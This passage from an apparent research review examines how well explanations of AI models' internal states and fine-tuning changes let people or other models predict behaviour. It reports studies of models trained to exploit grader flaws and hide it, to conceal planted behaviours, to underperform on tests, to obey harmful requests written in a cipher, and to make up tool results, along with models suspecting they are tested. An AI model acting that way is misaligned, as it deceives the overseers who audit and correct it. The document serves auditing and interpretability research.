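A smaller angle gives a higher score. The identification test compared the score of the verbaliser's account of a state with the scores of eight accounts of states from other conversations. Over 40 conversations, the matching account scored higher in all 320 comparisons.

For the truth test, another model rewrote one claim in each account and left 96–98% of the words unchanged. In one account of nine claims, it changed "trademark" to "copyright". A judge model screened out rewrites that kept the meaning, such as "benefits" to "advantages". The true account beat the remaining altered accounts only 60.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The standard error over 35 conversations was 6.7 points, so the result is about 1.5 standard errors above chance.

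One false word adds little to the reconstructor's error because the reconstructor already misses the real state by about 22 degrees. Changing one token moves its output by about 1.6 degrees, almost at right angles to that error, so the total error becomes roughly √(22² + 1.6²) ≈ 22.06 degrees. Rival explanations with one false claim did raise the error by 0.06 degrees on average, while light paraphrases that kept every claim raised it by 1.78. A true account in different words therefore raised the error about 30 times as much as a false account in nearly the same words.

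Another possible explanation is that the verbaliser and reconstructor had developed a private code, so the reconstructor couldn't read an outsider's text. Denamganaï checked this by having an outside model reword the accounts without changing their meaning. The typical rewrite moved the reconstruction only 2.1% of the way to the account of another conversation. This makes a private code unlikely, although the outside model was closely related to the pair.

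The evidence that accounts identify states is much stronger than the evidence that they fail to separate true from false. The 95% interval for the truth test runs from 47% to 73%, so the result is consistent with both guessing and a fairly useful signal. Halving the standard error would take about 140 conversations. The paper is a single-author draft that covers one autoencoder and one random seed.

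The test also assumes that the verbaliser's account was true before the rewriter changed it. This is a strong assumption, because verbalisers often invent details. If the original claim was already false, both accounts in the pair are false, and even a perfect reader would have no reason to prefer either. Such pairs would pull the result towards 50%.

The 60.2% also does not estimate how well people would do. Denamganaï regards the reconstructor as an unusually favourable reader, because it trained with the verbaliser and its score uses the real state, which a person never sees. But comparing angles may discard useful information. On a related task, a small classifier built on the reconstructor's output separated original accounts from altered ones 90% of the time, compared with 53% for the angle. A person given the verbaliser's description and the two candidates could simply choose the candidate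 that matched the description word for word, without learning whether "trademark" was right.

Every rival differed in a claim about the conversation that anyone could check by reading it. The test did not cover claims about what the model plans or intends.

### Where credit for an explanation comes from

Šekrst and Geld argue that reconstruction is least able to support claims about a state's role. Their example is a description with two clauses. The first, that the state responds to apologetic words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", helps to identify the state. The second, that the model is choosing to soften bad news, characterises the state by giving its role in producing the answer.

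If the reconstructor can already locate the state from the words "sorry" and "unfortunately", deleting the second clause doesn't affect the score. If the clause does move ĥ closer to h, it raises the score whether or not it is true. Replacing it with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only to the extent that the new wording moved ĥ.

They contrast this with tests that intervene on the model. In earlier work, researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas and found a feature that seemed to represent Texas. When they replaced it with one for California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. If the first feature had not represented Texas, the answer would probably not have changed that way, so the test could have refuted the explanation.

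The developers accept much of this. Anthropic warns in its announcement that explanations can be wrong, and it reads them for themes and tries to confirm findings by other methods before relying on them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims about the text hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, though the pattern was noisy. Šekrst and Geld reply that true claims about a text tend to be closest to the state anyway, and that none of the deleted claims concerned the model's reasoning.

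The developers' better evidence comes from steering, which means changing a model's internal state as it runs. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it". Before the model wrote the second line, the description of its state already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers edited the description so that "rabbit" became "mouse", ran both versions through the reconstructor, and took the difference:

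Δ = ĥ(edited) − ĥ(original)

They then added a multiple of Δ to the model's real state. The model stopped ending the line with "rabbit" when the multiple was large enough, and ended it with "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

Δ might simply make the word "mouse" more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt showed that even numbers would earn a reward, and the model nearly always gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered the model with the difference between the two versions. This increased odd answers more than a random push did. The edit named no number, so it probably changed something earlier in the model's decision. But the behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

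Šekrst and Geld accept that the edited words affect the model, but argue that this doesn't show that the original state was a "belief" about rewards. It might have been a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards one kind of output. This distinction often matters little to someone who wants to predict the model. The description suggested that the model's answer depended on the reward, and steering confirmed this, since changing the reward changed the answer. The reconstruction score could not have confirmed it.

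The disagreement matters more for claims that the model suspects it is being tested. Anthropic reports that descriptions indicated this suspicion on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, but in under 1% of ordinary conversations from users who allowed training on their data. The measure tended to fall when researchers made test prompts more realistic, and it rose when they steered the model with a direction taken from prompts stating that it was being tested.

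Šekrst and Geld point out that a state representing the artificial style of a test would behave much the same way. The steering result counts somewhat against that reading, because the direction came from a statement about testing. But the state could also represent testing as a topic. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked 50 of the company's internal coding sessions, the measure flagged two, both of them conversations about designing tests.

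Šekrst and Geld propose reporting the part of a description that identifies a state separately from the part that characterises it, and treating each claim about a state's role as a hypothesis until someone tests it by intervention. They also propose publishing the error rate on checkable claims as a minimum estimate of the rate on uncheckable ones.

### The faulty fine-tuning data

In one case, the descriptions led researchers to a verifiable fact about training. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read descriptions of the model's states in five such conversations, each with a different language. The descriptions repeatedly mentioned the reply's language long before the model began writing in it, and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages. In the Russian conversation, the mentions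 began before the word "vodka" in the user's message, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed the word to "champagne".

The model seemed to be guessing the user's "real" native language from slight and misleading cues. The researchers suspected it had learned this from training conversations in which someone had translated the user's message into English but left the reply in the original language. They later found examples like this in the fine-tuning data.

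The data could have contradicted the descriptions, so this is evidence that they were useful. They didn't have to be right in every detail, because the same theme appeared on token after token. It is harder to say how much they added, because nobody tried to find the fault without them. An engineer who saw only the English prompts and Russian replies might also have looked for mismatched pairs. Published cases probably also leave out many hypotheses that led nowhere.

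An auditing experiment compared a natural language autoencoder with other tools. Researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit flaws in the model that graded its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. This gave it odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. An AI auditor had to find the motive behind the habits without seeing the training data. According to Anthropic, it succeeded 12–15% of the time with the autoencoder and less than 3% with the other tools.

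The gain is large in relative terms, but the auditor usually failed even with the autoencoder. Before scoring the runs, the researchers changed the grading rules to give credit for evidence from inside the model, which probably favoured the autoencoder. The descriptions did not significantly increase the number of odd habits the auditor found. A person trying to predict the model's replies would need to know those habits as well as the motive.

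### What longer training improves

If reconstruction rewarded useful descriptions, longer training should make them more useful. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, November 2026) tested this using auditing questions with known answers. Its subject model was Qwen3-8B, another small open model.

One group of tests covers traits that the subject model picks up from a text but reports poorly when asked: a blogger's age group, the period of a book, and the native language of someone writing in English. Qwen3-8B usually identified these traits more accurately from descriptions of its own internal states than from the text. Claude Opus 4.8, a far more capable model, did much better than Qwen3-8B when both had only the text, so a skilled reader who has the text may gain less from the descriptions.

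Another test covers the effect of a misleading hint. Qwen3-8B saw 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square beside each correct answer, then one with the square beside a wrong answer. When it got the last question wrong, Bazzani and Mossing removed the square to see whether the answer changed. A judge model then read a description of Qwen3-8B's state at the final square and had to decide whether the hint had caused the error. Of their tests, this comes closest to predicting the effect of a change, because the correct verdict depends on how Qwen3-8B would have answered without the square.

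In a third test, Qwen3-8B had to look up a fact or check a status with a broken tool, and sometimes made up the result without saying so. The judge looked for signs in the descriptions that the model knew the result was false. The scores varied too much between training runs to compare versions of the autoencoder.

Bazzani and Mossing also used some simpler tests. They followed the scores through 500 training steps, averaged over 12 runs. Every score improved sharply in the first 100 steps, and then the scores diverged:

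| What the descriptions should reveal | Trend after the first 100 steps |
|---|---|
| A secret word that the model has learned to hide | Kept rising for most of training |
| A concept that researchers injected into the model's state | Kept rising for most of training |
| Whether a hint caused a wrong answer | Little change |
| A blogger's age group | Little change |
| The historical period of a book | Fell |
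| A plausible method behind a maths answer given without working | Fell |

The reconstructions kept improving throughout. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the two scores that fell did so because details useful to an auditor were replaced by details that did more to rebuild the state. They suspect that the states contain little more of the information relevant to the two flat scores. They cite work by Karvonen and colleagues in which natural language autoencoders did no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether an edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. If that holds more widely, even a truthful description of one state may be little help in answering counterfactual questions.

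Bazzani and Mossing also tried rewarding truth directly. A judge model gave credit for claims the text supports and penalised claims it contradicts. Using this reward throughout training made the descriptions vague and hedged, because the safest way to avoid false claims is to claim very little. This is the opposite failure to a unique description with a false detail. They got better results by adding the reward only for a final 50 steps. The share of accurate claims rose substantially, and the only clear loss was that the descriptions mentioned injected concepts less often.

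Denamganaï proposes training on pairs of true and false accounts that are equally specific, so that training would not reward vagueness. Both methods require someone who knows which claims are true. That is feasible for "the user has stopped taking her tablets", which can be checked against the conversation, but much harder for "the model is trying to please her".

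## Whether the predictor is a person or another model

In most of the tests so far, a language model read the explanation and made the predictions. GPT-4 simulated GPT-2's neurons, and a reconstructor, rather than a person, read the explanation of an internal state. But a company that wants to know whether its managers understand the flattery run needs a result about managers. A model's score can replace theirs only if the model reads explanations much as they do, and studies from 2026 give reasons to doubt that it does.

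### Why researchers use models as readers

Models are much cheaper and faster than people. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, recruited 28 volunteers and collected their predictions on 100 questions of each of seven types. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, used five language models to make about 400,000 pairs of predictions, with one prediction in each pair made without an explanation and the other with it. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability: LLM Simulators Can Bypass Explanations* (2026) also gives scale as the reason for replacing people with models.

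Models also make experiments easier to repeat. Once a manager has read explanation B, she can't answer as if she hadn't, so an experimenter has to test her beforehand or compare her with someone who hasn't read it. A model can start afresh for every question, and if it is an open model, another team can download it a year later and run the same test.

Some researchers train the simulator to make predictions. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the simulator has the same architecture as the subject model and learns to use explanations to predict that model's outputs. The paper justifies this by citing a positive correlation between simulatability scores and people's ratings of how useful explanations are. The correlation is limited support, because people can find an explanation useful without predicting any better after reading it.

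### When a model's score can stand in for a person's

A simulator's predictive gain (its accuracy with the explanation minus its accuracy without it) matches a person's only if the two have similar prior knowledge and use the explanation in similar ways. Prior knowledge matters because an explanation can add only what its reader lacks. And if one reader takes "flatters users about their plans" to include medical plans and the other doesn't, the same sentence will lead them to different predictions.

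The person and the model must also make similar errors, and equal accuracy doesn't guarantee this. Suppose a manager and a simulator each get 30 of 50 questions right, but the manager's mistakes are mostly about medicine and the simulator's are mostly about restaurants. An explanation that corrects false expectations about medicine will help the manager a lot and the simulator hardly at all.

Researchers who just want to know which of two explanations is better only need the simulator to rank them in the same order as people would, even if its gains are larger or smaller than theirs. A company that wants to certify that its managers understand a model also needs the size of the simulator's gain and its final accuracy to match people's.

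*This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes common checks on simulated people, such as whether people can tell model-written text from human text or whether a model's choices match the predictions of economic theory. A simulator could pass either check and still respond to an explanation quite differently from a person.

Two invented cases show how substituting a model for a person can fail in opposite directions. In the first, the simulator was trained on a lot of text about flattering chatbots, which already covered most of what the explanation contains. It predicts from the business conversations that the flattery will spread, a prediction the manager doesn't make.

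| Correct answers out of 40 | Manager | Strong simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Without explanation B | 22 (55%) | 34 (85%) |
| With explanation B | 30 (75%) | 35 (87.5%) |
| Predictive gain | 20 points | 2.5 points |

A company that looked only at the simulator's gain would throw away an explanation that teaches its manager a lot.

In the second case, the explanation reads: "The weight update is close to rank one and writes to the sycophancy direction in every domain we probed." An interpretability researcher would understand that the run made one simple change, which pushed the model towards flattery on every subject tested. A simulator trained on the research literature could work this out too and make better predictions. The manager would learn nothing she could use. The simulator's improvement might be a fair estimate of the researcher's, but it would be far too high for the manager.

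### Predicting decisions about patients and employees

Mayne and colleagues tested whether a model's explanations of its own decisions help other models predict its behavior. They gave 18 subject models questions from seven datasets, about topics such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. A subject model might read that a man in his forties has a certain kind of chest pain and normal blood pressure, decide whether he has heart disease, and explain its answer.

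The predictor saw this patient, the subject model's answer and a second patient. It predicted the model's answer for the second patient, once without the explanation and once with it. For most of the datasets, the second case was another real record that differed from the first in at most two attributes, with 1,000 such pairs from each dataset. The explanation never covered the second case, which limits answer leakage.

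A plain gain penalises explanations of behaviour that is easy to predict, because there are few errors left to fix. Mayne and colleagues therefore introduced Normalized Simulatability Gain:

NSG = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

A₀ is the predictor's accuracy without the explanation, and A₁ is its accuracy with it. Since 1 − A₀ is the share of predictions that are wrong without the explanation, NSG is the net share of those errors that the explanation removes. It is 1 if every prediction becomes correct, 0 if accuracy stays the same, and negative if the explanation lowers accuracy.

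For Claude Opus 4.5, the predictors' average accuracy rose from 74.0% to 81.4%, a gain of 7.4 points. The NSG is 0.074/0.260, or about 28%.

Every subject model's explanations improved prediction on average. The plain gains ranged from 3.8 to 10.8 points, and the NSG from 11% to 36.5%. An NSG of 100% was impossible because a subject model sometimes gives different answers when asked the same question again. A predictor that always predicted Qwen3-32B's most likely answer would have had an NSG of only 78%.

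NSG differed greatly between subjects. It was 43% for diabetes but only 6% for moral dilemmas, where the explanations of Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, scored −30%. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and making it swerve into four women. It let the car continue and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women were swapped, it made the car swerve.

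Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading when all five predictors are wrong despite having it. This happened in about 6% to 15% of cases for the models they list. Their count may overstate the harm, because it includes cases that the predictors would have got wrong without the explanation.

The predictors also differed from one another:

| Predictor | Accuracy without explanations | Accuracy with explanations | Plain gain | NSG |
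|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0% | 76.9% | 11.9 points | 34% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 66.9% | 77.8% | 10.9 points | 33% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.2% | 79.5% | 11.3 points | 36% |
| GPT-5 mini | 77.9% | 83.2% | 5.2 points | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.4% | 84.2% | 4.8 points | 23% |

The NSG column is the formula applied to the accuracies beside it. Normalising doesn't seem to remove the effect of the predictor's ability, since the stronger predictors gained fewer points and also removed a smaller share of their errors. The comparison is rough because the two best predictors covered far fewer pairs than the others.

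Some of the gain came from correcting the predictors' tendency to expect different answers for similar patients. When the subject model gave both patients the same answer, the predictors wrongly expected a difference 17% to 39% of the time without the explanation and 12% to 20% of the time with it. A person who assumes that similar patients will get the same answer would make fewer of these mistakes, so an explanation that corrects them would help that person less.

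### Whether a model knows something special about itself

An explanation might help the predictor just because it is sensible, even if it is unrelated to how the subject model reached its answer. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer. If the subject model has privileged self-knowledge (information about itself that an outside observer can't get from its inputs and outputs), its own explanation should help more than the replacement.

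The advantage appeared in all five families, from 1.7 points of NSG for Gemma 3 to 4.3 points for GPT-5. Some of it might come from a model's access to its own written reasoning, but the Gemma models don't write out reasoning before they answer.

Other models' explanations were still nearly as good. For the GPT-5 models, NSG was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with other models', and across the five families, other models' explanations kept 88% to 95% of the NSG. A plausible explanation from a model that happened to agree with the subject model was enough for most of the benefit. This is encouraging for companies that use a separate explainer, but it means that a large gain is weak evidence that the explanation draws on information from inside the subject model.

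### What happened when people made the predictions

Hong and Roth tested people as well as models. Their questions came from StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop, that require several facts to answer. Each participant saw a question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question, and predicted GPT-4's answer to the follow-up. In a second phase, they also saw GPT-4's explanation of its first answer. They rated their confidence from 1 to 5 each time and wrote a sentence or two about how they had decided.

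Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38. The NSG is about 5%, well below the figures for Mayne and colleagues' predictors. A two-point gain on 700 questions is about 14 more correct predictions. Hong and Roth report no significance test. If the phases were two independent samples, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.6 points, so the true gain could easily be zero.

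Confidence rose much more, by over a quarter of the scale's range. Everyone did the phase without explanations first, so practice could have contributed to both increases. The ratings aren't probabilities, so they can't be used to measure exactly how overconfident anyone was.

The gain also varied with how Hong and Roth made the follow-up question. The last column below gives the gain for GPT-4.1, the stronger of their two model judges, averaged over explanations that GPT-4 wrote before and after answering.

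| Follow-up question | People without explanation | People with explanation | People's gain | GPT-4.1's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds background facts | 76% | 82% | +6 | +1 |
| Replaces the key term with a related one | 76% | 80% | +4 | +20 |
| Changes an assumption | 36% | 40% | +4 | +22 |
| Changes a word of quantity or degree | 82% | 84% | +2 | +22 |
| Written freely by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% | +1 | +17 |
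| Written freely by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% | 0 | +19 |
| Written freely by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% | −2 | +20 |

People gained most on the type of question where GPT-4.1 gained least, so there is no sign here that the model's gains predict people's. However, each row has 100 questions, so much of the variation in people's gains could be chance.

When a follow-up question changed an assumption, people predicted worse than chance. In one example, GPT-4 said that Dustin Hoffman's Oscars couldn't replace bowling pins. The follow-up asked about Oscars modified to the size, shape and weight of real pins. GPT-4's explanation mentioned shape and weight, but also that the game would damage the Oscars. A reader can't tell which of these reasons would have to stop applying for GPT-4 to change its answer.

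The participants' comments show that they did well when an explanation stated a criterion they could apply directly to the follow-up. Other explanations misled them with a persuasive detail that didn't determine the next answer. As an example of how a reader can abandon a correct prediction, Hong and Roth describe a participant who read a comparison between mail carriers and people in more dangerous jobs, and inferred that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

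The models' gains were much larger than the people's, averaging about 30 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weaker judge, and 15 for GPT-4.1. But the models could decline to guess, which counted as wrong, while people had to choose yes or no. In one condition, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 66.0% to 80.9%, mostly because it attempted 92% of the questions instead of 77%. On the questions it attempted, its accuracy rose only from 86.0% to 88.1%. If it had guessed at random whenever it declined, its gain would have been about 7 points instead of 15.

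A more direct comparison is how often people and models made the same prediction, which would be half the time if both guessed at random. The weaker judge agreed with people 60% of the time without explanations and 59% with them. GPT-4.1 agreed with people 57% of the time both with and without explanations, averaged over the seven types of question. The more capable model was, if anything, a worse substitute for these participants.

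Most participants used language models often, but only two of the 28 reported in-depth knowledge of explainable AI. The explanations were in everyday English, so the study can't show what happens when an explanation requires expertise.

### Predicting surprising behaviour

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, chose surprising behaviour to study. They ran subject models on thousands of prompts, mostly from real chatbot conversations, and an AI investigator flagged unexpected responses. The investigator then edited the prompts and measured how often each behaviour still occurred.

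For example, in 26 of 30 responses, Gemma 3 27B said that the function call randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, when it returns numbers from 2 to 11. After the investigator renamed the function's two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made this mistake in only one of 30 responses. The original names had apparently misled it.

Each test item describes an edit and claims that it would change the frequency of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. Karvonen and colleagues kept an item as true if the edit had changed the frequency by 50 points or more, and as false if the change was 15 points or less. The false items were plausible, because the investigator had thought those edits promising enough to try.

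Five simulators, ranging from Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8, judged the claims first from the conversation alone and then with the subject model's explanation of its behaviour. The subject models were Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B. Their ordinary explanations did not improve any simulator's judgements.

Karvonen and colleagues then trained the subject models to write explanations like the investigator's reports, which list likely causes and the experiments that support them. The new explanations improved weak simulators' predictions but made strong simulators' predictions worse. Strong simulators could already predict well from the conversation. With no explanation, Opus 4.8 gave a true claim about Qwen3-8B a higher probability than a false one about 81% of the time. The trained explanations were confident and specific but often wrong, so they could lead a strong simulator to abandon a correct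 answer.

Another test also showed that the confidence meant little. Users described a personal dispute and gave their opinion about who was at fault. After training, Qwen3-8B's explanations cited the user's opinion as a reason for its verdict in 84% of the cases where the opinion had changed the verdict, and in 82% of the cases where it hadn't.

Even simulators of similar strength can use the same kind of text differently. Karvonen and colleagues let three frontier models consult descriptions from a natural language autoencoder, and measured how often each ranked a true claim above a false one:

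| Simulator | Conversation only | With the descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 81.9% | 81.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.4% | 80.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.3% | 65.4% |

The descriptions barely changed Opus's overall accuracy, but they made it more likely to predict that an edit would have no effect. Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that had an effect and rose from 74% to 81% on edits that didn't.

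Karvonen and colleagues also looked for privileged self-knowledge and found none. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict the effects of edits on their own behaviour and on each other's, using 23,944 examples in each case. The other model did as well as the model predicting itself. This is compatible with the result of Mayne and colleagues, whose outside predictors had not been trained on the subject model's behaviour. A predictor that has seen enough of a model's behaviour may gain little from the model's self-knowledge.

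Strong readers may also need less help than published successes suggest. A natural language autoencoder had helped Anthropic's researchers find mismatched translations in Claude's fine-tuning data that caused it to reply in foreign languages. Karvonen and colleagues described these replies to two older Claude models and asked each model ten times for five possible causes. Claude Opus 4.1 had the right cause among its first three guesses all ten times, and Claude Opus 4.5 did six times. But the people who wrote the description knew the answer, which could have influenced their wording.

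### Why the results differ

The strength of the simulator explains some of the disagreement. Stronger simulators gained about half as much as weaker ones from Mayne and colleagues' explanations and from Hong and Roth's, and the strongest lost accuracy with Karvonen and colleagues' trained explanations. But strength doesn't explain why ordinary explanations failed with weak simulators too. The choice of subject model doesn't explain it either, because Qwen3-8B's explanations raised accuracy from 72% to 80% on Mayne and colleagues' questions but didn't raise it on Karvonen and colleagues'.

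The kind of task is a more likely explanation. A decision about a patient depends on a short list of attributes, so an explanation that names the important ones gives a reader most of what they need to predict the decision about a similar patient. An odd response in a long conversation can have many causes, and the model may not mention the right one. For example, a model could give many sensible reasons for its error with randomNum without mentioning the words "max" and "min". Karvonen and colleagues selected unexpected behaviour, so they probably also selected behaviour that models explain badly.

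Results also depend on the test cases. When Mayne and colleagues let the second case differ from the first in up to five attributes, the NSG of Qwen3-32B's explanations fell. Hong and Roth's follow-ups often required knowledge of what GPT-4 believed about the world, which an explanation of another answer may not provide. The small gain in their study could therefore be due to the questions as much as to the people. To separate these effects, researchers would need to give people and models the same cases under the same rules for guessing.

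### Certifying that people understand

Suppose a company used a simulator to decide whether Karvonen and colleagues' trained explanations were good enough for its managers. The explanations would pass with a weak simulator and fail with Opus 4.8. The company would have to test some managers rather than rely on the more capable model, because its managers might read the explanations more like the weak one.

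Simulators are still useful before that. A positive gain shows that the text contains information at least one reader can use, and explanations that mislead several different models deserve a closer look before any person relies on them. A company could also test managers on a sample of cases and look for a simulator with similar accuracy before seeing the explanation, a similar gain from it and similar mistakes. If the results still matched on new cases, the simulator could reasonably replace the managers in testing more cases of the same kind. The company would have to check again if it changed the type of explanation or gave it to different staff.

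All three studies concern what a finished model does with particular inputs. Karvonen and colleagues explicitly exclude explanations in terms of the training data that produced a behaviour. Mayne and colleagues examined versions of the model Olmo 3 from different stages of training and found signs that its explanations became more faithful. However, they did not ask their predictors to forecast the effect of training.

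Prior knowledge could be an even bigger problem when the task is to forecast training. A model that has read research on emergent misalignment might foresee from the dataset alone what 200 medical conversations would do to the flattery run. An explanation would then add almost nothing to its predictions, even if the same explanation was a manager's first warning of the effect.

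## Explanations of what a fine-tuning run changed

After a fine-tuning run, researchers can test an explanation of what changed by comparing the models from before and after. They produce these explanations mainly by training the changed model to describe its own change or by tracing a new behaviour back to the training examples behind it. Many published scores measure whether an explanation matches a change the researchers planted, which is a weaker result than predicting what the model will do.

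### Three ways to be right about a run

An explanation of a finished run can meet any of three criteria:

- **Naming the planted change.** The explanation states what somebody deliberately trained into the model.
- **Predicting behaviour on new inputs.** A reader can use it to work out how the changed model will answer questions that nobody has tried.
- **Predicting the effect of a different dataset.** A reader can use it to work out how the model would have turned out with other training data.

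Suppose a researcher wrote the 1,000 flattering conversations as an experiment and recorded the planted change as "praises business plans whatever their merits". An explainer examines the fine-tuned model and returns "The model praises business plans even when they are bad". Any judge would give this explanation full marks for naming the change.

But like explanation A, it would lead the manager to expect sound advice about blood-pressure tablets. If the model has also started flattering users who ask about medicine, her prediction will be wrong even though the explanation contains no false statements.

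Next, the company tries to fix the data by adding 200 conversations in which the assistant criticises a weak business plan. The new run might remove the flattery everywhere, or remove it for business but leave it for medicine. The explanation fits both outcomes because it describes one finished model and not how the data produced that model.

### Training a model to describe its own change

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, introduced diff interpretation tuning. It relies on an adapter, a small set of extra weights that researchers can add to a model without altering the existing ones. The procedure has four steps:

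1. Choose a label yᵢ, such as "Harry Potter", and have a language model write conversations in the voice of a fan.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the base model on those conversations to get a changed model, Mᵢ.
3. Repeat this for thousands of labels.
4. Train one adapter, A, so that adding it to any Mᵢ makes the model answer the question q, "What topic were you trained on?", with yᵢ.

The last step minimises this loss:

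L(A) = −(1/n) Σ log P(yᵢ | q, Mᵢ + A)

Here n is the number of changed models, and P is the probability that Mᵢ with the adapter gives the right label. If the adapter works on changed models it wasn't trained on, the answers must come from how fine-tuning changed those models' weights.

Goel and colleagues trained each model to bring up its topic only if the user's message began with a code, such as "Your SEP code is 432", and to answer normally otherwise. They trained the adapter on 4,660 such models and tested it on 100 others. A judge model rated each answer's similarity to the true topic on a five-point scale. When asked the same question, fine-tuned versions of a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights averaged 4.76 with the adapter and 1.21 without it.

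The result is impressive as naming, but naming what a model learned can do little to help people predict its behavior. One of these models had learned to talk about the NBA, the American basketball league, but only after the code. A reader who knows only that its topic is the NBA would expect basketball in its replies to ordinary questions, and would predict those replies better with no explanation.

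Goel and colleagues also trained the adapter to report the code instead of the topic. It got none of 100 codes right for any of the five models. They suggest that a model needs only to produce a version of its learned behaviour to report a topic, but must work backwards through whatever detects the code to report a code. They say this is partly speculation. A three-digit code is also an unusually hard condition to recover, and "only when the user mentions business" might be easier. Still, the manager needs to know whether the flattery has such a condition.

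The adapter also had to match the kind of change. A second adapter, for models fine-tuned on news stories about a single event, scored an average of 4.22 for reporting the headline behind the stories. When each adapter was applied to the other's models, neither averaged more than 1.25. To choose an adapter, the user must therefore already know roughly what kind of change the run made.

Describing a wider range of changes is much harder. *Imprint Reader* (Chen, Lin and Shao, 2026) trained a model to describe new knowledge and new behaviour from weight changes. The training included unchanged and randomly changed weights to discourage invented answers. The model had 100 attempts at each new weight change, and a judge accepted at least one attempt for 2% of the knowledge changes and 16% of the behaviour changes.

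Researchers can also compare the outputs of the base and fine-tuned models directly. *Diff Mining* (2026) describes a method that subtracts the base model's score for each possible next token from the fine-tuned model's, then ranks the tokens by the difference. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explores a way to describe in words how models' internal states differ.

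### Models with hidden behaviours

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) extended diff interpretation tuning to Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion weights, and to far more varied changes in *Introspection Adapters*. They built nearly 700 fine-tuned models with behaviours such as odd habits, harmful role-play and deliberate underperformance. Some behaviour labels include the condition that triggers the behaviour, as in "When asked to fix spelling, I introduce additional errors instead". To reduce invented reports, they added a second training stage. A judge model rated reports from 1 to 10, and this stage favoured reports rated at least 7 over reports rated at least 2 points lower.

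Their main test was AuditBench, a set of 56 models. Each was trained to have one of 14 troubling behaviours, such as telling users what they want to hear, and then trained not to admit it. An AI investigator questioned each model using an auditing tool and wrote ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. The investigator succeeded if another model judged any of the ten correct. The success rate was 59% with the introspection adapter and 53% with the next-best tool.

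Allowing ten guesses is reasonable if an auditor will check them all. But a manager who only reads the list can't tell which guess to believe, and most of the guesses will describe something nobody planted. Shenoy and colleagues warn that the adapter has a high false-positive rate. It tends to report the behaviours it was trained on even in models that don't have them.

They also applied an adapter to two models that secretly underperform on tests. Its responses described behaviour of this kind 33.0% of the time, against 15.8% for AuditBench models that don't underperform. If one model in ten underperforms, a single such response would raise the probability that a particular model does so from 10% to about 19%, which is a good reason to investigate the model but not enough to predict that it underperforms.

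Another test used nine models that complied with harmful requests written in a cipher but behaved normally in plain English. A separate AI system used the adapter's responses to make five guesses about each model, and on average the guesses included the loss of refusals 57.8% of the time. The adapter's responses never mentioned the cipher. A manager who read that the model complies with harmful requests would probably test it in plain English, see it refuse, and wrongly conclude that the explanation was false.

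The adapter also worked poorly on a model with many related habits, which had learned to exploit 52 biases in the system that scored its answers and to hide this. Over 100 questions, the model reported 16 of the 52 behaviours with the adapter and 2 without it. One of the 16 had not been trained directly, so the adapter can reveal some of what a model has generalised. But even with the adapter, the model never reported the underlying aim of getting high scores from the system. Someone who knew that aim and the system's biases could have predicted many of the other 36 behaviours.

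A correct report could also be a lucky guess. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) therefore tests whether a model's report and its behaviour share an internal cause. In models that reported their preferences faithfully, the preferences were located in the same place as the mechanism that appeared to produce the report. The experiment covered only simple preferences in one family of models. The method can distinguish groups of models but can't certify a single model.

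### Tracing a behaviour to its training examples

Data attribution is the search for the training data that caused a model's behaviour. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) defines the aim as finding how a model's prediction would change if a particular training example were altered or removed. Retraining the model without each example in turn would measure the effect of removal directly but take far too much computation, so researchers use approximations.

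In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) studied a fault that nobody had deliberately trained into OLMo 2, an open model. The model sometimes complied with a harmful request if the user added a harmless instruction such as "no more than 50 words". It started doing this during preference training on 378,341 examples. Each example has a prompt, a preferred reply and a rejected reply, and training makes the preferred reply more likely relative to the rejected one.

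They ranked the examples by comparing two directions in the model's internal activity:

v(behaviour) = a(new reply) − a(old reply)

v(example) = a(preferred reply) − a(rejected reply)

score = cosine of the angle between v(behaviour) and v(example)

Here a(reply) is the average internal state at one layer of the model before preference training, as it reads that reply. v(behaviour) is the average difference over 150 prompts. A high score means the example pushes the model in the direction its behaviour changed.

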